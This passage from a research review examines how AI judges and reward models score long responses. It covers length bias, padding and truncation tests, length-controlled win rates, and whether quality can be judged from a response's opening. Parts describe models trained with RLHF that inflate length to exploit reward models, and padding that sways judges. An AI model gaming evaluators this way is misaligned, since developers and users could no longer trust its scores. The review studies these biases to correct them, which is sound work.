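If the correct order is A, B, C, D and the response gives A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs are in the right order and Kendall's tau is 0.67. A long preamble wouldn't change the score, because tau measures the order of the items, not where they appear in the response. It works only for tasks that have a correct order.

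There is some evidence on whether people like the most important information first. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues had each question answered in three styles: bullet points, an essay (thesis, arguments, conclusion) and a news article (main point, details, background). Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into grades from 1 to 6. For overall quality, bullet points averaged 4.1, essays 3.4 and news articles 3.1.

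The lead for bullet points was statistically significant. Essays and news articles differed significantly only in depth of coverage, where essays did better. Layout therefore seems to have mattered more than ordering by importance. But an essay that opens with its thesis also puts the main point first, so the comparison doesn't test how readers react when the conclusion comes last. The workers also had no task of their own to complete, so they lacked the main reason to want an answer early.

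### Current nugget evaluations ignore position

Most evaluations of long answers now use nuggets without any discount. The method goes back to a 2003 question-answering contest, which classed each nugget as "vital" or "okay" (*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, 2025). Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues automated it with AutoNuggetizer (*The Great Nugget Recall*, 2025). A language model lists the nuggets, sorts them into the same two groups and decides whether the answer supports each one fully, partly or not at all. The two texts in the worked example would both get full marks on such a test.

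Newer benchmarks keep this design. The AI judge in *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) labels each nugget as fully covered, partly covered or absent, and its instructions don't mention where in the answer the nugget appears. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) turns nuggets into question-answer pairs, which helps when a question has several valid answers, but the evaluator still only checks which nuggets are in the text. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (October 2026) cites evidence that models use a document differently depending on its position in their input, but its experiments use the established tests, which don't account for where a fact appears in the output. The five-bin sensitivity score for summaries does use position, but to locate errors rather than to reward an early answer.

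Ignoring position is reasonable if a reader will go through the whole text or another program will process it. For other uses, adding position should take fairly little extra work. A judge that decides whether an answer supports a nugget could also report the character at which the support ends, and the S-measure needs nothing more from the answer itself. The evaluator would have to decide how to handle nuggets that the answer supports only in part and repeated nuggets, for which the first mention is the obvious choice.

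Choosing the discount is harder. Researchers could show different people the same paragraphs in different orders and ask each person a question that the text answers. They could then base the discount on how long people took and how many gave up before reaching the answer, instead of on an assumed reading speed. The discount would probably differ between phones and desktop screens, and between checking a fact and studying a subject.

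## Do reward models and AI judges favour length itself?

Developers usually train models on scores from reward models and AI judges, which rate a whole response at once, rather than on nugget scores. Both often give longer responses higher scores. This may be because longer responses contain more information, or because the evaluator rewards length itself, which is length bias. Some evaluators have this bias, while several newer reward models have the opposite one and give correct answers lower scores for being long.

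The last 100 tokens of the 300-token chicken response repeat earlier points, so an evaluator that prefers the full response to a copy without them is rewarding length. An evaluator that prefers a copy with the supporting detail to one without may be rewarding content, because some cooks need that detail. Researchers therefore need to know what the extra text contains before calling a preference for it a bias.

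### The first evidence, in 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human ratings of long answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and AI-generated preferences about dialogues (RLCD). Responses got longer with all three sets, and more than doubled on WebGPT, from 100 tokens to 230.

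The researchers measured how much of the rise in reward came from length by sorting responses into 20-token length groups and comparing rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so about 98% of the gain came from writing longer responses. That figure is unreliable because few responses from before training were similar in length to those from after. When training used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more, and 85% of the gain came from length.

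They also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, any 156-token response scores 1 and any 78-token response scores 0.5. An AI judge then compared each trained model with its starting model:

| Preference data | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins after training on the learned reward | Wins after training on length alone |
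|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length formula did about as well as reward models trained on thousands of preferences. The judge may also have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight responses from the WebGPT starting model, their picks averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model trained on length alone won 56% of the time with an average of 118 tokens, so training must have changed more than length. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the trained model from repeating itself and pushed it towards fuller descriptions.

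In the preference data, the longer response was preferred only 56% to 63% of the time. Balancing the Stack data by length cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting model wrote shorter responses, which the judge preferred to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, though, balancing cut the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, so length imbalance in the data is not the only cause of the correlation.

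Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, tried to separate the reward for length from the reward for what people want. They trained a main reward model alongside a second one meant to absorb the effect of length, and disturbed the second model's input so that it could learn little about meaning. They reported better responses at a range of lengths, which suggests a reward model can learn at least part of what people want without relying on length.

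Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, turned to AI judges. GPT-4 usually preferred the longer of two responses to the same creative writing prompt, but the researchers point out that those responses may have been better. They therefore compared GPT-4's choices with human ones in a set of conversations:

bias = P(judge disagrees, when people chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees, when people chose the longer)

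GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, so both favoured length more than people did. The measure misses any bias that people share with the judge, and people in this dataset also tended to choose the longer response.

An unbiased judge wouldn't necessarily score zero either. Suppose the longer response really is better in 60% of pairs, and people and the judge each make random mistakes 20% of the time. The judge will disagree with people in 36% of the pairs where people chose the shorter response and 29% of those where they chose the longer, so it scores 0.08 without any bias. GPT-4's score is much higher than that, so random mistakes on this scale can't explain most of it.

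Saito and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Zheng and colleagues (2023), who padded lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded lists more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. GPT-4 could therefore reject crude padding and still favour longer responses in ordinary conversations.

### Reward models that mark long answers down

A controlled test changes the length of a response while keeping its answer the same. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution at greater length, to an average of 477 words. Five reward models scored the solutions, and the researchers counted how often each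 model scored the correct one above the incorrect one:

| Reward model | Correct and concise | Correct and verbose | Concise, after correction | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |

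DeBERTa, a reward model from 2023, does no better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong solutions to these problems when the solutions are of similar length. Its 83.7% for verbose solutions therefore comes almost entirely from length, or from something else that the rewriting added.

The four newer models do worse when the correct solution is verbose. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the short wrong solution above the long correct one 44% of the time. Developers trained these models on data selected to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

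The rewriting may also have introduced errors. The researchers verified the original solutions, but a small model that nearly triples a solution's length may make new mistakes, and a good reward model should give those solutions lower scores.

The correction in the last two columns works on the model's internal activations, the list of numbers h that it computes at the last token just before it produces the score. Fein and colleagues average h over verbose correct solutions, subtract the average over concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that separates long solutions from short ones. They then remove whatever part of h lies along it:

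corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The same step can correct a bias towards either verbose or concise solutions. Suppose a verbose solution measures 4 along this direction and a concise one measures 1. If a reward model adds half a point per unit, the correction subtracts 2 points from the verbose solution's score and 0.5 from the concise one's. If the reward model subtracts half a point per unit, the correction adds the same amounts back.

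The correction shrank the gap between concise and verbose solutions for all five models, from 25 points to 6.4 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was small enough to be due to chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broader test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction's success doesn't rule out errors in the rewriting as a cause of the gap, because the direction comes from the same kind of rewritten solutions and could capture anything typical of them, including mistakes or a laboured style.

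The study also shows that a correlation between reward and length can be misleading. Skywork-Llama-8B's rewards rose with length on RewardBench2 (correlation 0.27), even though it gave verbose solutions lower rewards in the controlled test. The longer responses in RewardBench2 may have been better, or may have answered prompts that tend to get higher rewards. DeBERTa's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07 after the correction, so most of it does seem to come from a bias.

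### Adding filler and removing content

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested AI judges on padded and truncated responses. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 short responses, averaging 64 words, and a longer version of each that added no new facts, averaging 178 words. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer response minus the share in which it preferred the shorter, so zero means no overall preference. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, ending each at a sentence boundary, and counted how often judges preferred the complete version.

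| Judge | Preference for longer, plain prompt | With step-by-step analysis | With analysis, scoring guide and both orders | Chose the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

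The −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which may well be chance, though Soumik reads it as a preference for concise responses. The difference disappeared when Claude Sonnet 4 had to analyse the responses before choosing, while GPT-4o went from no preference to a clear one for the longer response. Length bias can therefore depend on the judging prompt as well as the model.

Making the prompt more elaborate, with the analysis, the scoring guide and both orders, did raise Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human choices on a separate benchmark, from 58% to 69.5%. A developer who picks a judging prompt by its agreement with people could therefore end up with more length bias, especially if those people also favour length.

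In 16 of the 50 pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original, so the longer response was not the padded one. The scores therefore measure a preference for length more accurately than a preference for filler.

The truncation test is most informative for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The high scores of the other three judges are hard to interpret because a judge that always picks the longer response would score 100%. The missing part was also more than half of the answer and always at the end, which is much easier to notice than one missing warning in the middle.

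Formatting had a larger effect than length for four of the five judges when Soumik used the plain prompt in both tests. On the same scale, Claude Sonnet 4 and the two Gemini models scored between +0.68 and +0.76 for preferring headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. Llama scored +0.40, slightly below its score for length. Long responses often have more headings and lists than short ones, so some of what looks like length bias in everyday comparisons may be a preference for formatting.

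*AudioJudge* (2025) reports that every audio model tested as a judge tended to prefer the longer of two spoken responses with equal ratings. Formatting can't explain this preference in speech. The equal ratings also make it less likely that the longer responses were simply better, though they don't guarantee equal content. The effect on model rankings was small, partly because equally rated pairs made up only about 20% of the data.

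### Doubling the length of medical answers

The judges in Soumik's experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. In simulated consultations with patients, conversations twice as long ranked 1.66 to 3.00 places higher.

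These figures adjust for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the order in which the judge saw the answers. They are still observational, because nobody took an answer, lengthened it and had the judges rank it again. A model's answer may be longer than usual because it contains more relevant information. In a consultation, asking another useful question also adds words.

The judges had to score completeness as one of five qualities, which makes the two explanations even harder to separate. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so there was no independent check on whether the longer ones were better.

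Ansari and colleagues cite a more direct test by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026), who paired clinical responses with unrelated questions. Long responses still received high scores. They can't have earned those scores by answering the questions, though a judge might have given credit for irrelevant medical detail.

### Correcting a win rate for length

Benchmark designers can try to remove the effect of length after the judge has made its choices. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a fixed reference model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the model's win rate would be if the two sets of responses were equally long. They start by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

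P(judge prefers the model) = σ(model term + length term + prompt term)

σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a score into a probability. The model term reflects how good the model is compared with the reference, and the prompt term accounts for some prompts suiting the model better than others. The length term grows with the difference in length between the responses but levels off when the difference is large.

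The researchers then set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every prompt and average the results. Suppose that for one prompt the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the prompt term is zero. Removing the length term lowers the prediction from σ(0.8), or 69%, to σ(0.2), or 55%.

Correcting for length makes the benchmark harder to game. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be verbose. After the correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise responses may have left out something useful, so the remaining gap doesn't necessarily mean the correction failed.

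The regression can't tell why longer responses win, however. Suppose a model matches the reference in length and quality on 50 prompts, and wins half of those comparisons. On another 50 prompts it adds a safety warning that the reference lacks, and wins 80%. Leaving out the prompt term for simplicity, the correction gives:

| | 50 prompts, equal length | 50 prompts, longer with a warning | Overall |
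|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's choices | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Length term set to zero | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The regression attributes the whole 30-point advantage to length, so the model gets no credit for its warnings. The figures would be the same if the extra text were a useless recap that the judge favoured just as much, but in that case the correction would be right.

Longer answers may also have raised scores on a medical benchmark. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained open models on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench, where an AI judge checks responses against criteria written by physicians. After training, Apertus-70B's score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, and its answers became longer. The benchmark's length adjustment deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate below that. With the adjustment,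 the model's score rose from 35.7% to 40.3%, a gain of 4.6 points instead of 9.9.

Before the adjustment, completeness improved most across the six models. The adjustment therefore probably removed credit for some points that physicians had asked for, though Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues didn't test this. Some deduction may still be fair, since communication quality fell for four of the models. The adjustment also affects rankings. The researchers' version of Gemma-3-27B scored 1.4 points higher than MedGemma-27B, a medical model built on the same base, before the adjustment and 2.2 points lower after it.

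### Separating quality from the amount of information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judges mainly through the amount of information in a response. They attribute win rates to two factors, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which usually grows with length. They estimate information mass with conditional entropy, which is high when text is hard to predict from what is already known.

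In the chicken response, changing 74 °C to 47 °C would ruin desirability but barely change length. The supporting detail adds length and information mass. The recap adds 100 tokens but little information mass, because a reader could predict most of it from the text above. This account therefore distinguishes a preference for the supporting detail from a preference for the recap, while a regression on length treats them alike. Information mass doesn't measure usefulness, because an irrelevant fact can be as hard to predict as a needed one.

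AdapAlpaca corrects for length without estimating its effect. It has reference answers in several length ranges, and the judge compares each model response with a reference from the same range. The two can hold similar amounts of information, so the result depends more on desirability.

Because AdapAlpaca matches lengths, it also can't show which length serves the user. A 300-token response is compared only with references of about the same length, so a model isn't penalized for writing 300 tokens when 80 would do. A model that uses the extra length for a needed warning gets no advantage if the longer reference contains the warning too. AdapAlpaca is still useful for comparing how well two models write at a given length.

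### Which evaluators still favour length?

The bias isn't general, and among reward models it seems to have weakened. In the 2023 experiments, length and reward had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses per prompt on AlpacaEval questions, the average size of the correlation across their five models was only 0.10. The comparison is rough because the prompts and models differ, but the drop is large. The evidence that the bias has reversed covers only four models on school mathematics, where a few lines of working are usually enough. Those models may not give long answers lower scores when a question needs more explanation.

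Among AI judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured longer responses in 2025, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did so only under some prompts. For newer judges, the medical rankings suggest a strong link with length, but Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found weak correlations. When Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B compared the trained Gemma model with MedGemma-27B, their preferences correlated with the difference in length at 0.13 and 0.14. For one of the other models, the correlation was −0.14.

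None of these figures for newer judges comes from lengthening a response without changing its content. A developer can test any evaluator by adding a recap to some responses and deleting a needed point from others, using the same judging prompt as in practice. Some of the deleted points should come from the middle, because a judge that detects a missing ending may still fail to detect a missing step.

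## Can a response be judged from its opening?

An evaluator normally reads a whole response before scoring it, but may not need to. The first half is often enough to predict which of two responses people preferred, and in some tests developers can train on half the text with little loss. An opening is part of the response it predicts and also shapes what the model writes next, so these results don't show that the second half contributes little.

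### Training on the first part of each response

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, argue that the difference between a preferred and a rejected response is concentrated in the early tokens. They took three public sets of preference pairs, kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of every response, and trained small reward models on what remained. They repeated the experiment with SHP, a set of answers that people wrote and ranked. These are the models' scores on RewardBench, a collection of pairs that each contain a better and a worse response:

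| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Keeping 40% or 50% of the text cost at most two points and sometimes helped. Keeping 25% cost between 3 and 10 points.

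People wrote the SHP responses, while language models wrote those in the other sets, where generating text from left to right might have pushed the differences towards the start. Qi and colleagues conclude from the SHP result that left-to-right generation can't be the whole explanation. But people also write from beginning to end, and the SHP models scored only 54% to 56% on reasoning at every length, so they had little accuracy to lose there.

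The reward models were trained on truncated responses but tested on complete ones in RewardBench. These scores therefore show how much text a model needs in training to learn what people prefer, not how much it needs to judge a new response.

Two other experiments come closer to showing whether a response can be judged from its opening. In one, Qi and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They say in one place that they cut the training responses short, and in another that they cut the test responses. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40%, about 80% with the first 20% and 70.5% with the first 10%. Chance is 50%, so if they cut the test responses too, the first tenth of the text gave about half the advantage over guessing that full responses gave.

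They also used a DPO-trained model as a judge, scoring each response by how much more likely the trained model was to write it than the starting model. Scores for the openings alone often matched the preference labels, and the match improved as they included more of each response.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on full responses from Skywork pairs raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on cut responses gave 25.2% with the first half, 23.5% with the first third and 21.1% with the first quarter. Half-responses therefore worked as well as full ones, while quarter-responses left the model no better than before. The test isn't very sensitive, however, because DPO on full responses added only 3.4 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

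### What the totals hide

RewardBench has four sections: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Two of them moved in opposite directions when Qi and colleagues cut the training data:

| Training data and test section | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, chat | 80.7% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Skywork, reasoning | 70.4% | 77.7% | 81.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
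| RLHFlow, chat | 95.5% | 93.0% | 92.9% | 85.7% | 82.9% |
| RLHFlow, reasoning | 59.8% | 83.7% | 78.9% | 62.5% | 57.2% |

With Skywork data, accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 7.6 points at 50% and by 22 points at 33%. Higher reasoning scores offset much of that loss in the total. With RLHFlow data, the total rose at 50% only because reasoning rose by 24 points. The other three sections fell by about a point on average.

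Surprisingly, a reward model got better at reasoning after training on only the first half of each response. The second halves may contain cues, such as length or formatting, that mislead the model on reasoning questions, but Qi and colleagues don't test this. The improvement may also be random variation between training runs, since they report only one figure per setting and the Skywork reasoning score moves up and down as the responses get shorter.

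The small gain at 40% on Skywork also depends on how the researchers combine the sections, because their totals aren't plain averages. A plain average turns the gain into a small loss, from 75.9% for full responses to 75.7% at 50% and 75.2% at 40%. On UltraFeedback, the researchers' total falls slightly at 50%, but the plain average rises from 71.1% to 72.6%. These differences are too small to show whether cutting responses helps or hurts.

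Cutting responses by percentage also preserves their relative length. If one response has 300 tokens and the other has 200, keeping 40% leaves 120 and 80, so the first is still one and a half times as long. A reward model with a length bias can use that difference as a cue at any percentage.

In one test, the opening of a response only weakly predicted whether people preferred it. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, gave ordinary reward models equally long openings from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The opening of the preferred response scored higher in only 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, used in place of human readers, picked the preferred response from the first 50 tokens less than 65% of the time.

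HH-RLHF labels are hard to predict even from full responses. A reward model that Nikulkov trained on the same data got 72% right, so 60% accuracy is a little under half of the achievable improvement over chance. Xie and colleagues then trained reward models on pairs of truncated responses, and the largest model reached 64.7% accuracy with the first 50 tokens of each response. The openings contain some information about which response people will prefer, but much less than the results from cutting responses by percentage suggest.

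### Where preference training changes the text

Qi and colleagues also examined where DPO changes a model's choice of words. They compared a DPO-trained Llama 3 model with its starting model on 1,000 prompts, using the KL divergence at each token:

KL = average of log(P_trained(token) / P_start(token)), over the tokens the trained model would choose

Suppose the trained model begins with the answer 80% of the time and with a greeting 20% of the time, while the starting model does the reverse. The divergence at that token is 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln(1/4), or about 0.83. If both models assign the same probabilities to the next token, the divergence there is zero. In the experiment, divergence was high for the first few tokens and then dropped.

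The researchers next had the trained model write the opening and the starting model write the rest. For the same total divergence, these responses received higher rewards than ones made by blending the two models' word choices throughout.

To measure divergence late in a response, the researchers gave both models the same earlier text. Once an opening commits a response to a numbered list, both models will probably continue the list. Low divergence there therefore shows that training changed little in the later text beyond the effects of the opening. It doesn't measure how useful that text is, since two models can be equally likely to write a number the reader needs.

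Qi and colleagues warn that training which mainly changes the first few tokens may raise benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people want.

### Why the score of a part resembles the score of the whole

A prefix and the full response share text, so their scores will correlate even if no part of the response matters more than any other. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, show this with a simple model. Each token adds an independent amount to the score, and the amounts all have the same variance v. For the first t tokens of a response with L tokens, the covariance between the two scores is tv, because only the shared tokens contribute to it:

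correlation = tv / (√(tv) × √(Lv)) = √(t / L)

The first half of a response therefore correlates at 0.71 with the whole, and the first quarter at 0.50. Reaching a correlation of 0.8 requires the first 64% of the text.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation ρ also determines how often the prefix puts two responses in the same order as the full text:

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π

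If the useful signal were spread evenly through the responses, comparing only their first halves would put two responses in the right order 75% of the time, and comparing only their first quarters would do so 67% of the time. Accuracy has to exceed these figures, not just the 50% expected by chance, to show that the signal is concentrated early.

Three studies have scored parts of responses. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scored whole responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then only their first 100 tokens. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) did the same with blocks of 32 tokens, on 50 prompts, in responses of at most 128 tokens. Cheshmi and colleagues used two reward models to score halves of single steps in mathematical reasoning.

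| Source | Prefix | Measured correlation | Expected from shared text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | First 100 tokens | 0.81 | Depends on response length |
| Quamar and colleagues | First 32 tokens | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Quamar and colleagues | First 96 tokens | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Cheshmi and colleagues | Half of a reasoning step | 0.79 and 0.85 | 0.71 |

If the responses in Quamar and colleagues' data are the full 128 tokens long, as the expected values assume, the first 32 tokens predict the final score about as well as any quarter of the response would. The result for half of a reasoning step is moderately higher than expected, and the correlation in Cheshmi and colleagues' data passes 0.9 at 64 tokens. This let them discard weak attempts early and cut computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 without losing accuracy. An opening can help decide which attempts to discard even if it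 holds no more of the signal than its length would predict.

Short responses raise these correlations. Wang and colleagues note that some of their responses have fewer than 100 tokens. In those cases the "partial" response is the whole response, so the two scores are identical. If a fifth of responses are that short, the correlation among the rest is 0.7, and both groups have the same average score and spread, the overall correlation is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. Short responses may also explain part of the 0.97 at 96 tokens.

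Differences between prompts can have the same effect. Some prompts get high rewards whatever the response, which raises the scores of both the opening and the whole response. If prompts account for three quarters of the variance in both scores, the correlation will be 0.75 even when openings don't help predict which response to the same prompt is better. Wang and colleagues collected five responses per prompt, so the correlation could be calculated within prompts, but their figure of 0.81 appears to pool all the prompts.

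### Openings also steer what follows

A good opening can improve a response as well as predict its quality, because it affects every later token. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a stronger model write the first few tokens and a weaker model complete the response. Fewer than ten tokens from the stronger model raised the reward of the finished response. The researchers usually also made the weaker model's token choices less random, which may account for some of the gain.

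Quamar and colleagues tested where effort pays off. For each block of a response, their method generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. They used 120 candidates in total and gave most of them to the early blocks, spread them evenly, or gave most to the late blocks. GPT-4.1 then compared the results with ordinary responses from the same model. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

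| Task | Most candidates early | Even | Most candidates late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversation (HH-RLHF) | 78.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Positive film reviews | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.3% | 65.0% |

Concentrating effort on the early blocks helped most here. For harmful requests, such as how to break into another person's computer, this is fairly clearly because the first sentence usually settles whether the model refuses. But concentrating effort on the late blocks still beat ordinary responses easily, and it gave the best result on mathematics for two weaker models, DeepSeek-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Quamar and colleagues note that a plot twist in a story or the final return statement in a program may matter more than the opening.

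### Reward models that score every token

Nikulkov found that ordinary reward models are close to chance halfway through a response, which seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.81 that Wang and colleagues got from one. The results likely differ because Wang and colleagues submitted each opening as a finished response, probably with the usual end marker. These models learn to give a score at that marker. Nikulkov instead read the running score partway through a longer text.

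His own models, which he calls temporally coherent, are trained with two penalties to forecast the final score at every token. One is the squared gap between each token's score and the final score, and the other is the squared gap between the scores of neighbouring tokens. Training with a squared penalty produces a forecast because the average of the possible outcomes minimises the expected penalty. If the same opening leads to a final score of 6 half the time and 2 the other half, the best score for the opening is 4.

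Nikulkov illustrates the result with five answers to the question "What is the capital of Italy?":

| Response | How the score moves |
|---|---|
| Rome | Ends higher than any of the others |
| It is Rome | Falls at "It is", then rises sharply at "Rome" |
| Rome, also known as The Eternal City | Falls after "Rome", then partly recovers |
| Rome, GA | Falls after "Rome" |
| Rome, also known as The City of Love | Falls after "Rome" |

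Four of these answers begin with the same word, so no evaluator could rank them from that word alone. Two of the four then make a mistake, as one names a city in the US state of Georgia and the other gives Rome the wrong nickname. The opening of "It is Rome" scores lower than the complete answer, so judging from the opening could also underrate a response. The score also tends to jump at the marker that ends a response. Until then, Nikulkov notes, the model could still add a mistake or the missing answer.

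These models pick the preferred response from first halves far more often than ordinary ones do. The best, with 32 billion parameters, was right 88.9% of the time on Skywork pairs, compared with 93.6% for full responses. An 8-billion-parameter version gives results for three datasets. The last column estimates what the first half would achieve with an evenly spread signal, using the two formulas above and allowing for the model's mistakes on full responses:

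| Preference data | Full response | First half | First half, evenly spread signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 72.5% | 66.1% | 65% |
| UltraFeedback | 81.9% | 76.1% | 70% |
| Skywork | 92.1% | 84.6% | 74% |

On HH-RLHF, the first half of a response performs about as well as we would expect from any half. On Skywork it performs ten points better than that, so the text it shares with the full response can't fully explain the result.

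These results could mean that the signal is concentrated in the opening, or that quality is consistent throughout a response. A clear, accurate response is often clear and accurate throughout, so either half would identify it. Relative length may also help, because half of a longer response is still longer than half of a shorter one. None of these results includes the accuracy of judgments made from the second half alone, which would separate the explanations.

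### Useful words and useful positions

Preference signal may also depend on which words a response contains rather than where they are. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the most common tokens in HH-RLHF responses, mainly punctuation, spacing and words such as "the" and "is", make up 55% of the text. These tokens appear about equally in preferred and rejected responses.

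The researchers then edited responses and had an existing reward model choose between them:

| Text in each response | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Everything | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |
| Everything except frequent tokens | 61.4% |
| Everything except the same number of random tokens | 56.7% |

Frequent tokens on their own are almost useless for predicting the choice. Removing them lowers agreement by 6.4 points, from 67.8% to 61.4%, but removing the same number of random tokens lowers it by 11.1 points. The random deletion serves as a control because any deletion makes the text shorter and harder to follow. Without it, the 6.4-point fall might suggest that frequent tokens matter a good deal.

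Frequent tokens, which carry little signal, occur throughout a response, and so do words that could decide a comparison. A cut at the halfway point therefore removes both. Filtering by frequency is also crude, because the lists of frequent tokens include single digits. For models that process numbers digit by digit, the filter would remove the 4 from "74 °C".

Saini and colleagues also trained models with DPO while leaving about 50 frequent tokens out of the preference score but keeping them in the text as context. The length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 50.4% with ordinary DPO to 53.1%. But leaving out about 25 tokens lowered it to 48.2%, and leaving out 100 lowered it to 42.7%. If frequent tokens only added noise, leaving out the 25 most common should have helped a little.

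Leaving out 50 random tokens from the vocabulary made almost no difference (50.2%), but this is a weak control because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare. In a separate count, it took an average of about 21,000 randomly chosen tokens from the Qwen2.5 vocabulary to cover as much text as 52 frequent ones. The researchers didn't train a model with this fairer control.

### Controls for a truncation test

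A sound test would compare responses to the same prompt, so that differences in prompt difficulty can't inflate the result. It would cut both responses at the same number of tokens, such as 50, and leave out pairs in which either response is shorter than that. It would also vary the training text and the test text separately, because training a reward model on openings and testing it on full responses measures something different from doing the reverse.

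The evaluator should then score equally long pieces from the middle and the end. Suppose it picks the preferred response 85% of the time from the full text. These made-up results would point to different explanations:

| First 50 tokens | Middle 50 | Last 50 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | The signal is concentrated in the opening |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | The better response is better throughout |
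| 80% | 55% | 80% | The answer is in the opening and again in a recap |

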